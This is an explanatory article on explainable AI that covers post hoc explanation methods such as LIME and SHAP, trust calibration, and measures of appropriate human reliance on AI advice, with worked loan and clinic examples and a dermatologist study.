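# Explainable AI, Trust Calibration, Auditing and Meaningful Human Control

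## What an AI explanation is and what it was meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of this research concerns machine learning, in which a computer learns from past examples to predict, for instance, which borrowers will repay or which X-rays contain a tumour. In this field, an *explanation* is information given to a person about why the system produced its output. It may be a bar chart, a highlighted photograph or a few sentences of prose. Researchers and governments have promoted explanations as a way to help people judge when to rely on a system, to let auditors examine it, and to keep people in control of automated decisions.

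Writers on explainable AI do not agree on their terms. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 papers in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* and noted that papers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms. The distinction between models that are simple enough to read and models that need an explanation after the fact is still worth keeping, because much of the later argument depends on it.

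### Why an accurate model can be unreadable

Programmers who write a lending program by hand choose its rules and can say what each rule is for. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program that diagnosed blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis.

A learned model has no such list of reasons. Training starts with a general formula that has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large set of past cases with known outcomes. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the formula's predictions closer to those outcomes. This procedure does not favour parameters that stand for something a person could name. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and most affect the output only in combination with others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call it extremely challenging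 to convey a model's internal state to a layperson in a way that lets them reason about the system's behaviour.

The usual accuracy scores need only a model's predictions and the right answers, as Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A developer can establish that a model is accurate without knowing which regularities it depends on, and some of those may fail as soon as people start to use it. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

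Secrecy can also make a model unreadable. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

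An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Lipton's strict version of the test is that someone can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every step to the prediction. Rudin prints a whole model that passes. A learning algorithm produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and it predicts an arrest within two years for:

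- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three priors.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. A judge could check its output by hand and see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

A model from a simple family is not necessarily easy to follow. Lipton observes that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

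A *post hoc explanation* is computed after the output, for a model whose workings are not themselves readable. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes between how a model functions and how it behaved in a given case. Post hoc methods usually put a second, simpler calculation between the model and the reader, which raises the question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. This question always arises for post hoc explanations, but not for the Florida model, which is its own explanation. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the original model completely would be that model, and nobody would need the black box. People who build these methods accept much of this. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wrote that complete faithfulness is often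 impossible without a full description of the model, and aimed instead for an explanation that is faithful for inputs close to the case being explained.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without describing how the model calculates them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record but not race. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that did use race could reproduce most of the predictions. An explanation based on the second model, that a person is likely to be arrested because he is black, would be false of the original. Auditors therefore need a way to test whether an explanation is faithful to a model they cannot read.

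### The main kinds of explanation

The common post hoc methods differ in what they need and in what ends up in front of the reader.

| Kind | What the method takes in | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | One case, and the model's outputs for many altered copies of it | A short list of words, facts or image patches, each with a weight for or against the output |
| SHAP | One case, the model, and data on other cases | The average output, plus or minus a share for each input |
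| Saliency map | One image, and the network's internal gradients | The image with its most influential pixels highlighted |
| Counterfactual | One case, the model, and the outcome the person wanted | A change in the inputs that would have led to that outcome |
| Similar examples | One case, and the network's internal encoding of it and of stored cases | A few earlier cases |
| Written reasons | One case and the output, sometimes with the model's internal state | A passage of ordinary prose |

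LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are all forms of *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. Suppose a classifier has labelled an online message as being about atheism. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with a cap on the number of words in it (six or ten in the published experiments with people). The weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

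L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, *L* measures how badly *g* mimics *f* in the neighbourhood πₓ of the case *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result holds only near that one message. If the model's behaviour is strongly curved even there, no weighted sum will fit it well, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged.

One example shows why LIME attracted so much interest. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The words LIME listed as influencing its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about religion from other sources, the same classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

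In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing the image patches LIME highlighted, and three did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a flaw to people with the training to recognise it. But every student saw the same bad classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one. In a separate experiment, crowd workers without machine learning training compared explanations from two text classifiers and were good at picking the one that worked better on new material.

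Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a network's score for a given label, roughly as LIME's weights do for words. The method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would alter that score. Rudin objects that knowing which pixels matter explains little on its own. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Lipton also notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

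Explanation by example shows the user earlier cases that resemble the current one. A trained network encodes each case as a long list of numbers, and the method retrieves the stored cases whose numbers are closest to those of the current case. A doctor assessing a tumour, for example, would see the earlier tumours that the network encodes most similarly. The format is familiar to doctors because they also argue from precedent, but they still have to guess in what way the tumours are alike.

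Written reasons are the most familiar format. Lipton described an early version in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second, trained on remarks by human players, produced a commentary. He warned that the commentary might not describe the first model's decisions, however plausible it sounded. A large language model, a system that generates text, can now supply both the answer and the reasons for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-explanation. The reasons are still a second output of the system, and their fluency is not evidence that they are faithful to how it produced the answer.

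### A refused loan, worked through

SHAP and counterfactuals are easiest to follow with numbers. A hypothetical bank uses a model to predict applicants' risk of default from only their debt and job history, and refuses every application with a predicted risk above 40%. The average prediction across all applicants is 20%. For one applicant with high debt and a short job history, the model predicts a 50% risk, so the bank refuses her application.

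*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the 30-point gap between the average and her own figure among the facts about her. It uses a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players who earned it jointly. The rule requires the model's average prediction when only some of the facts are known. That prediction is 35% with only her high debt known and 25% with only her short job history known. How much each fact adds depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

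| Order in which the facts come in | Debt adds | Job history adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, then job history | 15 points (20 to 35) | 15 points (35 to 50) |
| Job history, then debt | 25 points (25 to 50) | 5 points (20 to 25) |
| Average: the Shapley share | 20 points | 10 points |

For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

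where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs and f(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. With two inputs, both weights come to one half, which gives the table above. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division of its kind to meet three conditions. The shares must add up exactly to the gap between the average and the output. An input that is absent must get nothing. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Exact calculation becomes impractical with many inputs, because the number of sets doubles with each one. Practical versions therefore work from samples, and often assume that the inputs are independent of one another, which debt and job history may well not be.

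Because the shares add up exactly, they can give a false impression of completeness. Her debt alone adds 15 points, and her job history alone adds 5. The other 10 points arise only when the two are combined, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly. The resulting shares, 20 for debt and 10 for job history, are correct as shares but don't show this interaction. A reader who sees only the shares cannot tell this model from one that simply adds 20 points for high debt and 10 for a short job history.

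A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant would have received a loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. For the invented applicant, the explanation might read: "With debt in the lowest band and the same job history, your predicted risk would have been 22%, and the bank would have granted the loan." The 22% cannot be calculated from the Shapley shares. Subtracting the 20 points for debt from 50% gives 30%, because the share compares knowing her debt with not knowing it, whereas the counterfactual replaces her debt with a particular low one. The attribution also does not include the 40% limit, which decided her case.

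Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change. A second counterfactual must exist here because the model's predictions for people with high debt average 35% across all job histories. At least one job history must therefore bring this woman's predicted risk to 35% or less, which is under the bank's limit, without changing her debt. Both counterfactuals describe only the model. They don't imply that paying off the debt would make her more likely to repay, and they don't hold if the bank replaces the model before she applies again.

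### How explanation became a goal

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up a large research programme on AI explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective contractors in August 2016. The slides list questions that users of machine-learning systems could not get answered, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The intended users were analysts reviewing items that a system had recommended from large amounts of video and other data, and operators sending autonomous vehicles on missions. The programme aimed to let them "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems.

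DARPA's explainable AI programme began work in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation, as Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some teams modified neural networks to learn more readable features, some built interpretable models, and some inferred explanations by treating the model as a black box, as LIME does. The programme ended in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues' retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

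DARPA's initiative initially assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning's slides plot this trade-off in a chart labelled "notional", and Rudin objects that no data lay behind it. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She acknowledges that image recognition is a harder case. For lending or bail, though, her argument suggests that post hoc explanations are needed because someone chose a model that is hard to interpret. The field mostly pursued post hoc methods rather than interpretable models. Afroogh and colleagues write that DARPA's initiative brought these methods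 into the mainstream and left interpretable design as an afterthought.

Control was a minor part of the plan, and managing the system mostly meant choosing when to use it. The slides include the aim of conveying how to correct the system's mistakes, but mark it "(perhaps)", and the scheme for evaluating explanations lists correction as "extra credit". The scheme did include a measure of whether users could predict how to intervene. In the vehicle scenario, however, the operator receives the explanation in a review after the mission and then decides which tasks to delegate next time.

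Law pushed in the same direction. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and many readers thought it contained a "right to explanation". Afroogh and colleagues say this right made explanation a compliance matter for companies, but Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no legally binding right of this kind. Their own proposal focused on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again, whereas DARPA had focused on the operator using the system.

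Between them, these projects had three goals for explanation. The first was *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, so that a loan officer would know when to doubt a predicted risk of 50%. The second was auditing, where a qualified examiner could test claims about the model and reconstruct its decisions. The third was control, meaning that people could stop or change a decision that should not stand.

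Explanations can at best improve what people know, by helping the officer learn when to trust the model and the auditor learn how it reached its decisions. Control over a decision also requires the authority to change it and an opportunity to do so while the change can still take effect, and explanations provide neither. They could therefore calibrate trust and support audits while still leaving nobody in effective control.

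## Trust, reliance and how to measure whether they are justified

Researchers studying autopilots, factory controllers and other automation distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act, more than a decade before DARPA began its programme on AI explanation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a diagnostic program's advice.

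Lee and See described trust as part of a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

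Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, call it objective and trust subjective. A credit model that is right 80% of the time does not become more trustworthy because a loan officer trusts it. An explanation may change how much she trusts the model or relies on it, but the model stays the same unless a developer uses the explanation to fix it.

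### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite ways people can fail with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. When the automation gives advice, the corresponding terms are *overreliance*, following wrong advice, and *underreliance*, rejecting right advice.

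Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system checks a machine 10,000 times and a fault is present at 10 of those checks. If the system detects every fault but also sounds at 5% of the other checks, it will give 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 98% of the alarms but will miss all 10 faults.

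Designers and managers, not just operators, can be at fault if they introduce automation without regard for its effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley called this *abuse*. It leaves people with whatever tasks the machine does not do, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

### Why more trust is not better calibrated trust

Trust is badly calibrated when it exceeds a system's capabilities, which Lee and See call *overtrust*, or falls short of them, which they call *distrust*. Raising trust therefore improves calibration only in people who trusted the system too little, and worsens it in everyone else.

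Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be misplaced in particular cases. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, and four in five applicants are salaried. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A loan officer who expects it to be right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but she has no reason to doubt it more when the applicant is self-employed. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also describe *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system instead of the whole. To help the officer, an explanation would have to improve both.

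Many researchers have asked a simpler question, whether people trust explainable systems more. Atf and Lewis statistically pooled the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results, in a meta-analysis. They found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). They call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but in their results section they call it weak, which fits the scale they use to interpret correlations.

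This correlation cannot show that explanations calibrate trust, because it measures only whether trust went up. An explanation that raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones could produce an average correlation near zero. In Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky test, explanations led most of the students to stop trusting a bad classifier, which improved calibration but would lower the correlation.

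The correlation also provides little evidence about reliance. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The direction of cause is uncertain too. Where the same people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, a general liking for the system could raise both scores. Atf and Lewis report that about 78% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result for any particular system.

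Atf and Lewis suggest that designers concentrate on making systems trustworthy rather than on increasing trust, because designers have more control over trustworthiness than over what users feel. They distinguish between pushing people to trust a system by showing them selected facts and giving them all the relevant information so that they can decide for themselves.

### Measuring reliance case by case

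To measure reliance, experimenters usually ask a person to answer first without help, then show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe three common measures that use some or all of these steps:

- The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the advice.
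- The *switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. Researchers usually calculate it only for cases where the two disagreed.
- The *weight of advice* is how far someone moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved.

If a doctor first puts the risk of cancer at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 40%, she has moved 10 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.2.

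None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. *Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly, so measuring it requires the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with introducing two measures in 2023 that use the correct answer. Both include only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

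*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = (first wrong, AI right, final right) / (first wrong, AI right)

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person held firm, out of all those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = (first right, AI wrong, final right) / (first right, AI wrong)

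Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on both measures. A person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who ignores the AI scores the reverse, so neither score means much alone. The two scores add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often for right and wrong advice, however often that is, so a higher total suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

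### The dermatologists

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used both measures in an online experiment with 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". They then saw a simulated AI's verdict and could move the slider. The AI was right on 19 images and wrong on five. The doctors knew that it was about 80% accurate, but it gave no explanations for its verdicts.

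In 1,384 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 139 of them, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. In another 569 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept that answer in 487 of them, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. The doctors mostly kept their own opinions, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they missed most of the benefit of good advice. Over all 5,352 cases, their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. If they had accepted every AI verdict, they would have been right 79% of the time.

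The simpler measures give very different impressions of how much the same doctors relied on the AI. Their final answers matched the AI's in 67% of cases, counting a match whenever both were right or both were wrong, but most of that agreement existed before the doctors saw the AI's advice. When a doctor and the AI initially disagreed, the doctor switched to agree with the AI only 11% of the time.

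The RAIR and RSR add up to slightly less than 100% because, as scored, the doctors gave way to wrong advice slightly more often than to right advice (14% against 10%). The scoring makes this comparison unfair, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer in the middle of the slider as wrong. A doctor who was right could become "wrong" just by growing less sure, while a doctor on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to become right. On the weight of advice, which avoids this problem, right advice had slightly more influence than wrong advice. This is weak evidence that the doctors could tell right advice from wrong.

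The experiment also bears on whether trust should be the target. Doctors who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its advice, both right (a higher RAIR) and wrong (a lower RSR). We would expect this if trust makes people more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it. Doctors with longer medical experience tended to trust the AI less and to accept less of both kinds of advice. But trust explained only about 6% of the differences in how far doctors moved towards the advice. Doctors rated their trust in the AI after using it, so their behaviour during the task may also have influenced their ratings.

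### How accuracy can mislead

It may seem simpler to check whether people make more correct decisions with an explanation than without one. This is worth knowing, but it does not measure appropriate reliance. Take a yes-or-no task in which the advice is right 80% of the time. If people accept a share *a* of all advice without regard to whether it is right, and give the opposite answer otherwise, their accuracy is

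0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

When users accept 70% of the advice, their accuracy is 62%. If something persuades them to accept 90%, their accuracy rises to 74%, even though they are no better at spotting errors and the share of wrong advice they reject falls from 30% to 10%.

The last column of the table adds someone who can partly tell good advice from bad.

| In 1,000 decisions | Accepts 70% of all advice | Accepts 90% of all advice | Accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice |
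| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 560 | 720 | 640 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 200) | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 620 | 740 | 740 |

The people in the last two columns are equally accurate, but one catches five times as many of the AI's errors as the other. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference. The same problem arises whenever the advice is better than a coin toss, because accepting more of it then always raises accuracy. A merely persuasive explanation would therefore appear to improve people's judgement.

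If the only aim is to make more correct decisions, 74% is better than 62%, however people get there. But accepting every recommendation would be better still, at 80%, and the person would then contribute nothing. Accuracy justifies having a person in the process only if the two together beat the better of them working alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. Where the person is there to catch the system's mistakes, as a doctor or a loan officer often is, the figure that matters is the number of wrong recommendations they reject. Total accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

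### Three rival views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to score these experiments. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found three views. Ten studies took what they call the *traditional* view, in which researchers compare the final answer with the advice and ignore how the person reached it. Ten took the *appropriateness* view, which is the source of RAIR and RSR. Two took the *dominance* view, in which researchers assess whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed the decision.

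The dermatologists' 5,352 answers show how much depends on the choice.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
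| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

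On the traditional view, the doctors overrelied in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, or 56%. On the appropriateness view, they wrongly gave way in 82 of 569, or 14%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the 543 cases in which doctor and AI were both wrong from the start. The doctors made these errors before seeing any advice, so it is odd to blame them on reliance. But leaving them out ignores the possibility that a second wrong opinion reassured a doctor who would otherwise have looked again. The appropriateness view better isolates how the advice changed people's answers, while the traditional figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors would get past its doctors.

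Researchers also define overreliance differently. Those who take the dominance view call switching to correct advice "beneficial overreliance", but others would not call it overreliance at all. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which cases each one counted as overreliance.

Raees and Papangelis also tallied how the factors that these studies varied affected appropriate reliance, and found seven positive results, five negative and six with no explicit effect. The factors include more than explanations and other aids. The positive group includes obtaining a second opinion and *cognitive forcing*, meaning designs that make people think about a case before they accept the advice. The negative group includes harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI. Explanations appear only in the other two groups. Those based on deductive reasoning had a positive effect, while explanations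 by example and feature attributions, the family that includes LIME and SHAP, had no explicit effect. The tally also gives small and large studies the same weight and does not measure the size of an effect.

Few participants in these studies were people who would use such systems at work. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay users or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Most studies examined one-off decisions, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes as someone gets to know a system. The dermatologists, by contrast, were professionals judging the kind of case they see in practice, though they had no patient history.

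All the measures work best when there is one piece of advice and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with large language models often have neither. A user may talk with the model for an hour, accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or ask for career advice that has no correct answer. They suggest recording how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, how its influence builds up over a conversation, and whether the user checks its sources. For open-ended tasks, they would define overreliance as relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired outcome. This definition doesn't require a known right answer, but it would also count a sensible decision as overreliance if it failed through bad luck.

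## When an explanation can improve a decision

Measures of reliance show whether an explanation helped people, but not why. Researchers can use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could help before they run an experiment. The theory treats the explanation as information, which has value only if it can lead a person to make a better decision than they would have made without it.

### The value of information

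Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, use this approach to study people who make decisions with AI advice. A decision problem has four parts:

- The *state* is the fact that matters and that the person does not know for certain, such as whether a patient has a tumour.
- The *action* is what the person chooses, such as ordering a biopsy.
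- The *utility* is a number for how good each action is in each state.
- A *signal* is anything the person observes that may bear on the state, including a scan, a prediction or an explanation.

The theory then imagines an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs, and who always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With a set of signals *V*, this reasoner achieves on average

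R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

where *v* is what the reasoner observes, *a* the action, *s* the state and *u* the utility. Nobody with the same information can do better, so R(V) serves as a benchmark. The value of an extra signal is the amount by which it raises R.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, each with a lump that is either irregular or smooth and either growing or not. A needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed tumour does 4, so a biopsy is worth ordering when the chance of a tumour is above 20%. An AI system flags every lump that is irregular or growing, and its explanation lists the features that triggered the flag.

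| Lump | Patients | Tumours | AI output | Explanation | Best action | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular, growing | 250 | 150 | Flag | "Irregular, growing" | Biopsy | 100 |
| Irregular, not growing | 250 | 30 | Flag | "Irregular" | No biopsy | 120 |
| Smooth, growing | 250 | 80 | Flag | "Growing" | Biopsy | 170 |
| Smooth, not growing | 250 | 10 | No flag | None | No biopsy | 40 |

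An ideal reasoner who sees only the flags will order biopsies for all 750 flagged patients, because 35% of them have tumours. The total cost is 530. If the reasoner also sees the explanations, it can skip the biopsy for lumps that are irregular but not growing, where the risk is only 12%. The cost falls to 430, so the explanations are worth 100. But they are worth nothing to a reasoner who can see the scans, because that reasoner can reduce the cost to 430 without the explanations.

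This holds for any explanation computed from the case and the prediction. If *X* stands for the features of the case, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof is that the features and the prediction together determine the explanation, so an ideal reasoner who has them already knows what the explanation will be. Seeing it therefore changes neither the probability they assign to a tumour nor the best action. This also holds for methods such as LIME that use random sampling, because the randomness is unrelated to whether the patient has a tumour.

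The result implies that an explanation can only help by making up for something the user lacks. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the same argument applies to predictions, which a model also calculates from the features. An ideal reasoner with the scan wouldn't need the AI at all. Sometimes the user lacks information. A loan officer may not have seen all the records that a credit model used, and an explanation that mentions two missed payments gives her a new fact. More often, the user has the information but doesn't know how features, predictions and outcomes are related. A radiologist can look at the whole scan without knowing how much each feature should change her estimate, or when this particular model tends to be wrong.

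### Potential value and actual effect

An explanation's *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain from it. Without scans or AI, the best policy in the invented clinic is to order a biopsy for everyone, at a cost of 730. The explanations could reduce that to 430, so their theoretical value is 300.

However, doctors already have some information. Suppose they order biopsies for all irregular lumps and no smooth ones, which costs 680. The *human-complementary value* is what an ideal reasoner who already had the information in the doctors' decisions could still gain, which here is 250. An explanation that pointed to growth could supply all of it, but one that pointed only to irregular outlines would supply none, however faithful it was to the model, because the doctors already act on outlines.

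The *behavioural value* is the average improvement from showing people the explanation in addition to the case and the prediction. Only an experiment can measure it. If the doctors ignored the bare flags, but the explanations persuaded them to biopsy smooth, growing lumps as well, the cost would fall from 680 to 530. The behavioural value would be 150, even though an ideal reasoner with the scans would gain nothing from the explanations.

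The distinction helps diagnose why an explanation failed. If the human-complementary value is close to zero, a clearer display will not help, because the explanation adds almost no useful information to what people already use. If it is high but the behavioural value is low, the explanation contains useful information that people are failing to use.

Guo and colleagues found such unused information in data from an earlier experiment on deepfakes, videos altered by neural networks. Participants had estimated the probability that a video was fake, seen a computer vision model's prediction, and then revised their estimates. The researchers used the same Shapley rule as SHAP to calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain by adding each of seven visible features, such as blurriness and a flickering face, to the participants' judgements or to the AI's. The flickering face added the most to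 the human judgements and the least to the AI's, which suggests that the AI was using a cue that people largely missed. Showing people the prediction closed only part of this gap.

An explanation could draw attention to the flicker, as Guo and colleagues suggest, though they did not test one. It could save effort by marking a change between two scans that a doctor would otherwise have to compare region by region. It could also show how the model behaves. A loan officer who learns that a credit model depends heavily on salary history has a reason to doubt its output when the applicant is self-employed.

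### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

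In a large class of problems called NP-complete, finding a solution may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is quick. The proposed solution is called a certificate, and Fok and Weld think a useful explanation works like one.

Answers that people can check make even a poor adviser worth having. If an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, a person working alone is right in a share *h*, and the person can always tell whether the AI is right, together they will be right in a share

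a + (1 − a)h

of cases. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 categories. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help. The formula assumes that people do just as well on the cases the AI gets wrong, which may be optimistic if those cases are harder.

The same style of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still needs to see the rest of the review, which may say that the film was terrible.

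Most feature attributions resemble the film review. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom expose errors in a useful way. The explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong, so the user has no reason to doubt it. It can also be bad when the answer is right, and a user who notices the flaw may reject good advice or, at best, have to solve the case from scratch. An explanation can still usefully expose an error when the flaw is glaring, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung.

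Some answers can't be checked when the decision is due. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no explanation can verify that either one will repay. In other cases, an explanation can sometimes prove an answer right but not prove it wrong. A valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

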